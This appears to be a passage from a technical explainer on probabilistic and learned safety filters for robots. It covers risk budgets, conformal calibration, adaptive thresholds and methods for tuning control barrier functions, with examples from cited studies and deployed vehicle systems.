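The first three added terms in the previous section need a known limit on the error, but many errors have no useful limit. Engineers instead describe foot slips, wind gusts and position errors with a probability distribution. The most common choice, the Gaussian, gives even a very large error some small probability. With such noise, a filter can't guarantee that the system will never leave the safe set. It can only limit the chance of leaving within a stated time, so the engineer has to choose both an allowed risk and a time horizon.

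### Why noise rules out a permanent guarantee

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor 1 metre wide, and at every step a random push moves it sideways. The pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Even a perfect filter, which returns the robot to the middle before each push, cannot keep it in the corridor when a push exceeds 50 centimetres. About one push in 1.7 million is that large. At ten steps a second, the robot leaves the corridor after two days on average. If the standard deviation is 15 centimetres, it leaves after about two minutes.

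*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that when the disturbance is unbounded, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1.

A system that runs in continuous time can become unsafe even if the expected rate of change of h is always at least −h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved a theorem, published in 2021, that such a system stays safe forever with probability 1. The counterexample is a particle that moves at random along a line. The safe set is the positive half of the line, and h is the particle's position. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h inside the safe set, so the particle meets the condition but still crosses the boundary. If it starts 1 metre inside and its position spreads by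 a standard deviation of 1 metre in the first second, it has a 32% chance of crossing within that second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds. The paper lists five later papers that had relied on the theorem.

They also show that a permanent guarantee requires the expected margin h to rise at a rate of about σ²/h near the boundary, where σ is the strength of the noise in h. If the noise spreads a robot's position by 10 centimetres in a second, the filter must drive the robot away from a wall at about 1 metre per second when it is 1 centimetre away, and at about 10 metres per second when it is 1 millimetre away. No real machine can keep this up as h approaches zero. Even a push that grows without limit is not enough if it grows too slowly. For example, the system can still reach the boundary if the push is proportional to 1/√h.

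### Risk per step and risk per run

For a filter that runs at fixed intervals, the engineer can set δ, the largest acceptable chance that one step breaks the sampled decay rule:

P[h(next) ≥ (1 − s) h(now)] ≥ 1 − δ

If the system is in the safe set and the rule holds, the system is still in the safe set at the next step. A system that has been safe so far therefore stays safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying these conditional probabilities over a horizon of H steps gives

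P(safe for all H steps) ≥ (1 − δ)^H

To keep the risk for the whole run at or below ε, the right-hand side must be at least 1 − ε. Solving for δ gives the condition that Mestres and colleagues prove:

δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H)

Suppose a filter runs ten times a second and is allowed to fail in 5% of 20-second runs. Then ε is 0.05 and H is 200, so δ is about 0.00026, or one failure in 3,900 steps. A one-hour run has 36,000 steps, so the same 5% limit allows only one failure in about 700,000 steps. When ε is small, δ is close to ε/H.

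Using the risk meant for the whole run as the risk at each step makes a filter far too loose. If each step is allowed a 5% risk, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 200 steps is only 0.0035%. As with the decay rate, the right setting depends on the sampling period. A filter that runs twice as often takes twice as many steps in the same run, so its δ has to be about half as large to keep the same overall risk.

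### What it costs not to know the distribution

To satisfy the rule with probability 1 − δ, the filter must target an average outcome that is better than the rule requires by some buffer. The size of the buffer depends on what the engineer knows about the noise.

If the engineer knows only the average and standard deviation of the noise, Cantelli's inequality gives a buffer of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, the buffer can be much smaller.

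| Risk per step, δ | Cantelli buffer | Gaussian buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3 standard deviations | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.00026 (5% over 200 steps) | 62 | 3.5 |
| 0.0000014 (5% over 36,000 steps) | 838 | 4.7 |

With noise of 1 centimetre per step in the corridor, the Gaussian buffer for a 5% risk over 200 steps is 3.5 centimetres. The Cantelli buffer is 62 centimetres, which is more than the distance from the middle of the corridor to either wall, so no position is far enough from both walls.

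Cantelli's buffer is so large because it has to cover every distribution with that average and standard deviation, including a worst case that real noise rarely resembles. In that case, the outcome is almost always slightly better than average, but with probability δ it is 62 standard deviations worse than average.

The Gaussian buffer relies on large errors being as rare as the Gaussian formula predicts. Suppose the noise instead follows a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, which produces large errors more often. A buffer of 3.5 standard deviations then fails about once in 270 steps instead of once in 3,900. If the robot spends all 200 steps at the limit of its buffer, the risk for the run is 52% instead of 5%.

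Mestres and colleagues give a condition for engineers who know even less. The condition uses Markov's inequality and requires only the average amount by which the next margin exceeds what the rule requires, and an upper limit, b, on that excess. The average excess must be at least b(1 − δ). When δ is 0.00026, it must be at least 99.97% of b, which leaves room for almost no noise.

Recorded disturbances can replace assumptions about the distribution. In the scenario approach, the filter searches for an action that satisfies the rule for every disturbance in a data set. Hoeffding's inequality instead uses the average over the data set, plus an allowance for sampling error. Both methods add a second probability, the chance that the recorded data are unusually mild. If that chance is β at each step, it can grow to βH over a run of H steps. With β = 0.01, confidence in the guarantee falls to 80%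 after 20 steps and to zero after 100. For a 5% risk over 200 steps with 80% confidence, the paper's formula for the scenario approach requires about 62,000 recorded disturbances, even if the disturbance is a single number.

### A four-legged robot in a corridor

Mestres and colleagues tested these conditions on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor 1 metre wide. The robot took 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, with Gaussian sideways noise and a δ of 0.1. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for the whole run was therefore 0.9^20, or about 12%. They ran each method 400 times and increased the noise until the filter could no longer find a permitted action.

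| Condition | Information used | Noise at which no action was left | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markov | Average, upper limit | 3 cm | 3.5 ms |
| Cantelli | Average, variance | 16 cm | 3.8 ms |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 samples, limits on the noise | 13 cm | 3.9 ms |
| Scenario | 113 samples | 21 cm | 80 ms |

Under all four conditions, far fewer runs left the corridor than the permitted 88%. Mestres and colleagues take this as a sign that the conditions are too cautious. In general, the conditions with fewer violations also ran out of permitted actions at lower noise levels. The Hoeffding guarantee did not strictly cover this simulation, because it assumes limits that Gaussian noise does not have.

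The team then sent a real robot across a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. They measured the disturbances over 5,000 steps and used the Hoeffding condition. Without a filter, or with one that ignored the noise, the robot kept sliding out of the safe set. With the Hoeffding filter, it stayed inside in four of five runs. The improvement is clear, but five runs are too few to check a probability level, since four successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

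### Bounds closer to the measured risk

If the real risk is far below the permitted risk, the filter keeps the machine further from the boundary than the engineer asked. Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) reduce the gap between the two risks in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* by using the distance to each wall as the margin. Noise then shifts the margin by an amount independent of the action. The filter needs only one number per wall, which is the shift that the noise exceeds with the chosen small probability. It can estimate this number from ranked data without assuming that the noise is Gaussian.

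The simulation used the same corridor, with noise of 3 centimetres per step and a nominal controller that steered towards a wall. The table compares the paper's filter with the scenario condition over 500 runs of 20 steps.

| Permitted risk per run | Samples | Measured risk, scenario | Measured risk, Teuwen | Time per step, scenario | Time per step, Teuwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 254 | 5.8% | 43.6% | 1.1 ms | 0.9 ms |
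| 50% | 2,580 | 0.4% | 20.6% | 4.9 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 10% | 108,430 | 0% | 3.8% | 390 ms | 1.3 ms |

The new filter uses up to about half of the permitted risk, partly because it divides the risk equally between the two walls, although the robot is usually near only one. At a permitted risk of 10%, computing the scenario condition takes almost four times as long as the step. Teuwen and colleagues also tried two distributions with more large errors than a Gaussian. The measured risk moved slightly closer to the 10% limit but stayed below it.

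Black, Fainekos and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Under Uncertainty*, found an even larger gap in an older method. They simulated a robot that had to stay inside a circle while its controller steered towards a goal outside. The older method's bound on the risk of leaving the circle depends on where the robot starts. For a start halfway to the boundary, as measured by their barrier function, the bound can never fall below 50%. In their simulation the bound was 50.5%, but the robot never left the circle in 100,000 runs.

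Their risk-aware filter keeps a running total of how much its actions have moved the robot towards the boundary, and compares that total with what the noise could add in the remaining allowance. With the limit at 50.5%, the robot left the circle in 45.8% of the runs. With the limit at 1%, it left in 0.01% of them, and still went closer to the boundary than with the older filter at 50.5%. A tight bound is useful because the actual risk is then roughly the risk the engineer set, but an engineer who had relied on the older method's hidden safety margin would get nearly the full 50.5% risk.

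The permitted risk also changed how a simulated car merged onto a busy motorway. At a limit of 1%, the car merged safely in all 1,000 runs, always behind a particular vehicle. At 12%, 86 of the 1,000 runs were unsafe, and the car merged ahead of that vehicle in a quarter of the safe ones.

### Calibrating a learned filter

All of these methods require a formula for h. A filter that learns from images has only a score for how dangerous each proposed action looks, and the score need not be a true probability. Conformal calibration turns such a score into a threshold with a known miss rate:

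1. Collect n hazards, meaning actions known to lead to failure, that played no part in training the filter.
2. Compute the filter's score for each hazard and rank the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate δ and calculate k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and refuse any action that scores at or above it.

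The proof is by counting. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the n old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter lets it through only if it takes one of the lowest k places. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. The proof does not require the score to be accurate. A filter with a poor score has the same miss rate but usually refuses more safe actions.

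Mootz and colleagues used 598 calibration hazards and a δ of 2% in their maze with a hidden block. The formula gives 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to 11, so the threshold was the 11th smallest score. They took only one hazard from each recorded episode because actions from the same episode resemble each other.

The method needs at least one score to choose from, so k must be at least 1 and the number of hazards, n, must be at least 1/δ − 1, where δ is the miss rate. A miss rate of 2% requires 49 hazards, and 1% requires 99. A miss rate of 0.00026 would require about 3,900 hazards, such as spilled sweets or broken vases.

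The bound holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so any particular set can produce a threshold that is too loose. With 598 independent hazards and a δ of 2%, the true miss rate exceeds 2% in about a third of calibrations, though it rarely goes much above 3%. With 49 hazards, the minimum for this δ, the true miss rate exceeds 5% in about one calibration in twelve.

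The bound also applies only to a single step. About 17% of the logged actions in the maze were hazards. If a controller proposed hazards at that rate and the filter independently missed each one with 2% probability, at least one would get through in roughly 18% of 60-action runs. An engineer who wants to limit the risk over a whole run has to choose a smaller δ or calibrate on whole runs.

Finally, the guarantee fails if the mix of hazards changes. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left planned actions for future work, but a planner may run into a different mix. Even with the same mix, the miss rate can differ between types of hazard, as it did for hazards caused by the block.

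### The same miss rate with very different refusals

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrated two filters on a real robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, which was either full of rice or empty. The filters had to prevent spills. One used only a camera, which could not show whether the bottle was full. The other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

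Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that spilled rice. The team calibrated each filter on 50 spills with a target miss rate of 12%. The camera-only filter then had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 24%.

In 50 trials with a full bottle, both filters let 14% of the spills through, close to the target. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch wrongly blocked 40% of the pours and the camera-only filter 82%. Calibration made the camera-only filter safe enough to meet its target, but could not supply the information that touch provides.

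The filter can also lose information, as it did with the block in the maze. To measure this loss, Mootz and colleagues divided the logged data into cells of similar encodings and actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

A filter that makes one decision per cell can block every logged hazard only if it refuses every cell that contains one, including the safe actions in those cells. Its false-block rate on the logged data is therefore at least the overlap, and a filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

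For example, suppose one cell holds 50 safe actions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and a third holds 20 safe actions and 19 hazards. The overlap is 50%, because 50 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that must catch every hazard therefore has a false-block rate of at least 50%. If the designer accepts one miss among the 20 hazards, the filter can allow the actions in the second cell, and its false-block rate falls to 20%.

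The table adds the overlap to the results for the three encodings in the maze. The last two columns use a miss rate of 2% and count the runs in which the goal was reachable.

| Image encoding | Overlap | Safe actions refused at a 1% miss rate | At a 5% miss rate | Goals reached | Runs stalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model used for planning | 96–97% | 40% | 20% | 39% | 61% |
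| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 43% | 20% | 32% | 68% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 21% | 11% | 72% | 22% |

The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly changed the model's overlap, and the ball reached fewer goals than with the original model.

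The overlap is better for comparing encodings than for predicting refusals. The deployed filters did not make one decision per cell, and their false-block rates were far below the overlap. The overlap also depends on cell size. When the team divided the encodings into 200 cells instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the planning model and 37% for the separate encoder. If the cells were so small that every action had its own, the overlap would be zero.

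A low false-block rate depends on the classifier as well as the information it receives. When the same small classifier received the exact positions of the ball and block from the simulator, it refused 26% of safe actions at a 2% miss rate, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. The positions contained all the information it needed, but it had not learned to use them as well. The experiment covers one maze and one world model, so the size of these differences may not carry over to other robots.

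### Thresholds that adapt to model error

A fixed threshold can't respond when conditions change after calibration. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts it at every step. The filter makes a prediction with an allowance for error, observes what happens, and updates its working miss rate:

δ(next) = δ(now) + η(δ − miss)

Here δ without brackets is the target, miss is 1 if the error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. The filter sets its next allowance so that only a share of past errors exceed it, and this share is the working rate δ(next). With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which makes the filter stricter, and each prediction within the allowance raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five is a miss.

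This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even if conditions change, but it is weak at first. If the working rate starts at the target, these settings keep the share of misses within 17/T of the target after T steps. That bound is 28 percentage points after 60 steps. It takes 340 steps to shrink to 5 points, or 23 seconds at 15 steps a second, by which time a robot may have finished its task.

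In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply adaptive conformal inference to a switching filter with a learned safety value. After each step, the filter compares its earlier estimate of safety with the updated one, and raises the switching threshold if the estimates have been too optimistic. In two simulated navigation tasks, it had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, limits how often the nominal controller takes the learned value below its threshold in the long run. It does not limit the number of collisions, and the lapses it allows can happen when they are most dangerous.

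The signal can also miss errors in the model, because the filter compares two outputs of the learned value function. If both rely on the same wrong model, they can agree while the robot heads for an obstacle. *When World Models Lie* reproduces this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts. The error signal of Huriot and colleagues' filter stayed at zero for several steps, the threshold did not adapt, and the car crashed.

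Cao and Bansal's alternative compares the world model's prediction with the next camera image, after encoding both in the same form. Recent prediction errors set the radius of a region around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest value of V in that region. If the model predicts well, the region is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately, the region grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

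They also tested the method on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed, with four different filters. The 480 runs covered normal conditions, a sudden jerk of the dustpan, and delayed camera images. In normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed throws. With the jerk, the fixed threshold and Huriot and colleagues' filter rescued very few, while the new filter still rescued most. With delayed images, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many as the new one. The extra search raised computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available.

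In a separate simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the team disturbed the world model, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the fixed threshold, but its caution left the task unfinished in more runs. A filter that treated all unfamiliar situations as unsafe had the fewest failures but often stalled.

These results are much stronger than the theorem guarantees. For the settings on the real arm, it guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error exceeds the allowed radius in at most 45% of steps, plus the 17/T for adaptation. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter makes recovery movements absent from the calibration data.

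## How engineers choose and adjust the settings

Most engineers still choose a filter's settings by hand. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) notes that engineers often tune the decay rates before deployment and then keep them fixed. According to *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021), they frequently judge the result by eye, which is hard even for experts. If the designers of the sensing, planning and control systems each allow for their own worst case, the complete robot becomes extremely cautious. In practice, engineers then loosen the robustness settings and give up part of the theoretical guarantee.

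*Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a filter that learns the error in its model and allows for it with a confidence interval. The designers used a 60% interval because a wider one made the controller too cautious at the start. They chose the level to get the behaviour they wanted, not to match a risk they had decided to accept. The filter had no safety violations in the reported experiments.

### Sweeping a setting

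In a more systematic procedure, the engineer first works out the physical limits on the settings. For example, a robot approaching a wall at up to 2 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared has a maximum α of 2.5 per second. The engineer then simulates the task at several values of α and compares the results. The table shows this comparison for the approach from 10 metres, using the same formulas as before.

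| α (per second) | Least time to the wall at current speed | Share of time with the filter active | Delay compared with no filter | Peak braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 s | 74% | 6.8 s | 1 m/s² |
| 1 | 1 s | 48% | 2.7 s | 2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | 0.67 s | 34% | 1.5 s | 3 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 25% | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² |
| 2.5 | 0.4 s | 19% | 0.7 s | 5 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.25 s | 11% | 0.35 s | 8 m/s² |

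Raising α from 0.5 to 1 saves about four seconds, but raising it from 2 to 2.5 saves only 0.3. An engineer might therefore choose 1.5, which is 0.8 seconds slower than the physical limit and leaves 40% of the braking in reserve for worn brakes or a slippery floor.

A real sweep also varies the starting positions, obstacles and disturbances. The engineer plots the task cost and the intervention rate against the lowest margin across all runs, because the average margin can be high even when some runs failed. Finally, the engineer tests the best settings on hardware. On the truck, these tests revealed the actuator delay that the simple simulation had left out.

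A value that works with one controller may not suit another. *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Mohammad and Bezzo, 2025) reports tuning α for the same simulated wheeled robot with two nominal controllers. With a controller that planned 15 steps ahead, α = 0.025 was too cautious and α = 0.5 hardly changed the commands. With a simpler controller that did not plan ahead, the best fixed value was 4.

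Sweeps also become impractical when a filter has many settings. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) lists seven for one filter that learns unknown properties of the machine. Testing every combination of five values per setting would take 78,125 simulations. The paper reduces the work by explaining what individual settings do. For example, a higher learning rate speeds up the estimates but may cause oscillations, while the weight on the barrier term does not affect forward invariance.

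### What commercial software tells users to tune

MathWorks tells Simulink users to complete several steps before tuning. They write down the machine's model, define h and differentiate it until the action appears. They then supply the derivatives, connect the nominal controller and, optionally, enter the actuator limits.

If the action appears after one differentiation, the user tunes a constraint factor and a constraint power. With a power of 1, the factor is the decay rate α. If it takes more than one, the user can instead choose poles, which are numbers that set the rates of exponential decay. For a robot with mass, poles at −p₁ and −p₂ give the constraint

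ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + p₁p₂h ≥ 0

This is the second-order barrier with gains p₁ and p₂, so the braking limit on the gains applies to the poles as well.

MathWorks warns that the filter may spoil properties of the original controller, such as its stability margins, and tells users to verify that the combined system still meets the original control objectives. If it doesn't, they can redesign the original controller to tolerate larger errors in the strength and timing of its commands. Engineers need to check separately that the actuators can satisfy the safety constraint in every state the filter allows.

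### What 100 safe trials can show

Kim's simulated robot had no collisions in 100 trials at some settings that its brakes could not support in the worst case. If the trials are independent and each has a collision probability p, the chance that all 100 are safe is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If engineers run 100 trials without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n trials without a collision, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials.

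A sweep weakens this evidence because the engineer picks the best setting after seeing the results. Suppose 25 settings all have a true collision rate of 3%. Each has only a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without a collision, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 70%. The engineer may then choose a setting for a perfect record that is mostly luck. The 3/n limit applies again if the engineer tests the chosen setting in new trials.

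The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so thousands of runs among stationary obstacles provide no estimate of the collision rate among moving ones.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that one trial on a real machine can take minutes and strain the hardware. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials because it builds a statistical model of the results so far. For each untried setting, the model predicts a score μ, where lower is better, and an uncertainty σ. One common version next tries the setting with the lowest value of μ − βσ, where β controls how strongly the search favours settings with uncertain predictions.

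An ordinary search may try gains that make the machine unstable or make it draw too much current. A safe search also models the safety constraints and tries only settings that it predicts will satisfy them with high probability.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization*, use Bayesian optimization to tune barrier filters. The search can also tune the nominal controller and practical settings such as the update frequency. A setting is acceptable if every constraint has a value g ≤ 0. The search starts from a setting known to be acceptable and is supposed to try only settings that are acceptable with probability at least (1 − δ)^q, where q is the number of constraints and δ is the chance of error for each.

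The printed formula does not support this guarantee. If the model's uncertainty is right, g can be as high as μ_g + βσ_g, so a cautious search should require that sum to be at most zero. The paper's condition is instead μ_g − βσ_g ≤ 0. With μ_g = 1 and βσ_g = 2, this condition allows a setting that the model predicts will fail. Changing the minus to a plus would fix the argument.

The experiments tested the method in two simulations. In one, a cart had to swing a pendulum upright without leaving its track. In the other, a car followed a lead vehicle in a detailed driving simulator. Each search began with 50 settings and then tried 100 more, and the team repeated each search 20 times.

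| Search method | Pendulum: final cost | Pendulum: acceptable settings | Car: final cost | Car: acceptable settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 21.05 | 55% | 200.11 | 12% |
| Evolutionary | 19.96 | 89% | 194.31 | 67% |
| Safe Bayesian | 19.22 | 100% | 189.91 | 90% |

The safe search reduced the final cost by 9% and 5% compared with random search. Its larger advantage was trying far fewer unacceptable settings. Even so, about one in ten of the settings it tried on the car failed, usually because the filter had no permitted action. Such failures are harmless in a simulator but would be a serious problem on a road.

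In a separate pendulum test, Wang and colleagues tuned only the filter's two gains. Both started at 1, and after 40 trials the search had raised the first to 7.7 and lowered the second to 0.3. The cost fell by 13%, from 25.74 to 22.44. That improvement is relative to one hand-picked pair of gains, so a simple sweep might have achieved much of it.

The result also depends on which measure the engineer chooses to minimise. In another of the paper's examples, a robot passes a round obstacle on its way to a target. Of three settings, the one with the lowest combined measure of position error and control effort took the robot closest to the obstacle, while another got it to the target sooner. A search that minimises such a measure will use up spare safety margin wherever doing so lowers the measure. An engineer who wants to keep some spare margin has to include it in the measure or make it a constraint.

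### Asking people which behaviour they prefer

Some goals are hard to express as a number to minimize. *POLAR* (2022), which describes a toolbox for learning from human preferences, points out that people's views of a robot's real-world performance are subjective. The toolbox's developers used an early version to tune the barrier settings of a four-legged robot.

Cosner and colleagues describe the method. A person watches the robot run with different settings, says which run was better and labels each one safe or unsafe. From these answers, the algorithm estimates a rating for each setting, with an uncertainty. It considers a setting for the next trial only if

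estimated rating + λ × uncertainty > boundary between unsafe and safe

A positive λ makes the algorithm rate uncertain settings more favourably, much as the minus sign does in Wang and colleagues' formula. Here the team chose this deliberately. The filter already allows for disturbances and measurement errors, so the team treats a run labelled unsafe as undesirable rather than catastrophic. A search that had to avoid every unsafe setting could also rule out good ones.

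In 50 simulated searches, the algorithm tried fewer unsafe settings with this rule and found the best setting about as accurately as without it. The team then used the rule on the four-legged robot in simulation, in a laboratory and outdoors. The chosen setting has an input-to-state safety guarantee, like the truck's.

### Tuning the controller and the filter together

A filter can keep a robot safe and still stop it from finishing its task. Suppose a massless robot heads for a goal directly behind a round obstacle. The nominal controller commands it forwards, the filter adds a backwards correction, and the robot stops where the two cancel.

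Changing α cannot remove such a point. While the standard filter is correcting the action, ḣ equals −αh. For a robot at rest, ḣ is zero, so h must also be zero. The robot therefore gets stuck on the boundary, at the same point for every positive α.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tune α, the nominal controller's gains and the weights the filter gives corrections in different directions. With equal weights, the correction pushes the robot directly away from the obstacle. Unequal weights can also push it sideways, which may get it round the obstacle. At each training step, the method simulates 512 starting positions and adjusts the settings to bring the robot closer to its goal.

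If, at the start of training, the decay rate is positive and the nominal controller is stable without the filter, both remain so throughout training. The positive decay rate keeps the safe set forward invariant. The method does not guarantee that the filtered robot will reach its goal.

In the simulations, however, training removed every stuck point that attracted nearby paths. Inside a circular area, the original settings had two stuck points, one of which attracted the robot, and the team saw none after training. The theory implies that this kind of controller always has at least one stuck point around a single obstacle, but after training that point no longer attracted the robot. Among five elliptical obstacles, the original settings had three attracting points, but after training every sampled path reached the goal.

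All these tests used a massless robot without actuator limits, so they do not show that the tuned α would be safe for a robot with mass.

### Gains that change while the machine runs

A fixed gain has to suit every situation the machine meets. Parwana and Panagou therefore let the gains change during operation. For a second-order barrier, the first gain must satisfy

α₁ ≥ −ḣ/h

For the wall robot, this means α₁ must be at least v/d. At each step, the algorithm predicts the next state, raises a gain if the constraint would otherwise have no solution, and later lets the gain return to its preferred value.

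Raising the gain leaves the machine's braking power unchanged. If the robot keeps moving at 2 metres per second, the required gain is 1 at a distance of 2 metres, 4 at half a metre and 20 at 10 centimetres. The safety proof therefore assumes that the gains stay within a fixed range and that a permitted action always exists. The algorithm checks only one step ahead, so it cannot guarantee that both conditions will continue to hold.

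The algorithm was tested on a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a leader travelling at 10 metres per second. The leader slowed down for 10 seconds, and the car had to stay at least 10 metres behind it with braking limited to 0.4 g. With fixed gains, the filter ran out of permitted actions before the end of the 50-second run, but with adjustable gains it always had at least one. The second gain rose from 0.7 as the brakes approached their limit and later returned to that value. The gap shrank to about the 10-metre minimum and stayed there, so the car finished the run with almost no margin.

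The same paper adapts the gains to nearby robots. The filter relaxes its constraint for a robot that leaves plenty of room and tightens it for one that heads straight for the robot the filter controls.

Mohammad and Bezzo's method lowers α before a narrow passage, so the robot turns early and lines up with the opening, and raises it again once the robot is aligned. A neural network learned when to make these changes by training on 40 simulated obstacle courses. Training rewarded progress and distance from obstacles, and penalised collisions and violations of the barrier rule. This training does not guarantee safety, and the engineers chose the allowed range of α by trial.

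The team then ran five trials in each of 50 new courses. The table shows the share in which the robot reached its goal.

| Filter | Controller that plans ahead | Simpler controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71% | 65% |
| Fixed α | 78% | 68% |
| Learned changes in α | 98% | 72% |

With the planning controller, the learned method beat a fixed α by 20 points, but that fixed value was 0.5, the loosest in the allowed range. With the simpler controller, the team compared it against the best fixed value they had found, and the gain was only 4 points, which could easily be chance with 250 trials per method. The choice of fixed value may explain why the two gains differ. Mohammad and Bezzo suggest instead that the simpler controller benefits less from a better α because it considers only the nearest obstacle at the current moment. Testing the planning controller with several fixed values would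 help separate these explanations. The team also ran the learned method on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, and both reached their goals.

*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* adds checks before each change to the gain. Several neural networks predict how risky each candidate gain would be over the next few moments and how long the robot would move slowly. The filter rejects a candidate if the networks' predictions differ too much, or if any network predicts that the average risk in the worst 1% of outcomes would exceed a safety limit. It then chooses the remaining candidate with the shortest predicted time spent moving slowly.

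The paper proves that the robot stays safe if every chosen gain stays valid until the next change. The networks only predict this, so the proof doesn't cover the filter as it runs. Conformal calibration on 200,000 simulated trajectories sets the limit on disagreement, but it guarantees only that the filter wrongly rejects at most 5% of familiar trajectories. It doesn't limit how often the filter accepts a bad prediction in an unfamiliar situation. If no candidate passes, the filter gradually lowers the gains, which also has no guarantee.

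The simulations included four machines among 24 to 60 obstacles, with 1,000 trials for each method and machine. The table gives the share of trials that reached the goal, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Machine | Fixed low gains | Fixed high gains | Adapted gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robot | 22.7% (42.9%) | 16.7% (0.3%) | 93.6% (0%) |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0% (2.6%) | 1.6% (1.3%) | 96.7% (0%) |
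| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 14.7% (0%) | 46.4% (0%) | 99.7% (0%) |
| Car-like vehicle | 3.6% (93.0%) | 0% (0%) | 93.4% (0%) |

With high gains, most trials on the wheeled robot and all trials on the car-like vehicle ended because the filter had no permitted action. Low gains were not reliably safe either.

The adapted gains did much better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting them. The adapted versions used a filter that corrects one action at a time, while the fixed versions generally used one that plans several steps ahead. The fixed versions also used only a low or a high setting, so a value in between might have done better. For each machine, 1,000 trials without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

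The paper's aircraft example shows more directly why a changing gain can help. A simulated aircraft with both wings and lifting rotors had to slow from 20 metres per second, pass an obstacle and land. It crashed with high gains, while low gains made it pitch up, take a large detour and land after about 13.5 seconds. The adaptive filter kept the gains low while the aircraft was moving fast, which made it slow down early, and then raised them. The aircraft passed below the obstacle and landed in about 10 seconds.

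### Aircraft, cars and robots near people

In deployed systems, engineers consider the drawbacks of unnecessary interventions from the start when they choose the settings. The US Air Force began fielding an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a terrain map and intervenes at the last moment, rolling the wings level and pulling up at about 5 g. Its designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. Nuisance activations impede the pilot, so the designers could not keep adding margin until every crash became avoidable.

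For cars, the regulator limits both kinds of error. In 2024, the US road-safety agency NHTSA issued a rule on automatic emergency braking that requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour. The rule also includes two false-activation tests at 50 miles per hour, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. In these tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking. Passing them rules out two known causes of false alarms, but the tests give little information about the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic.

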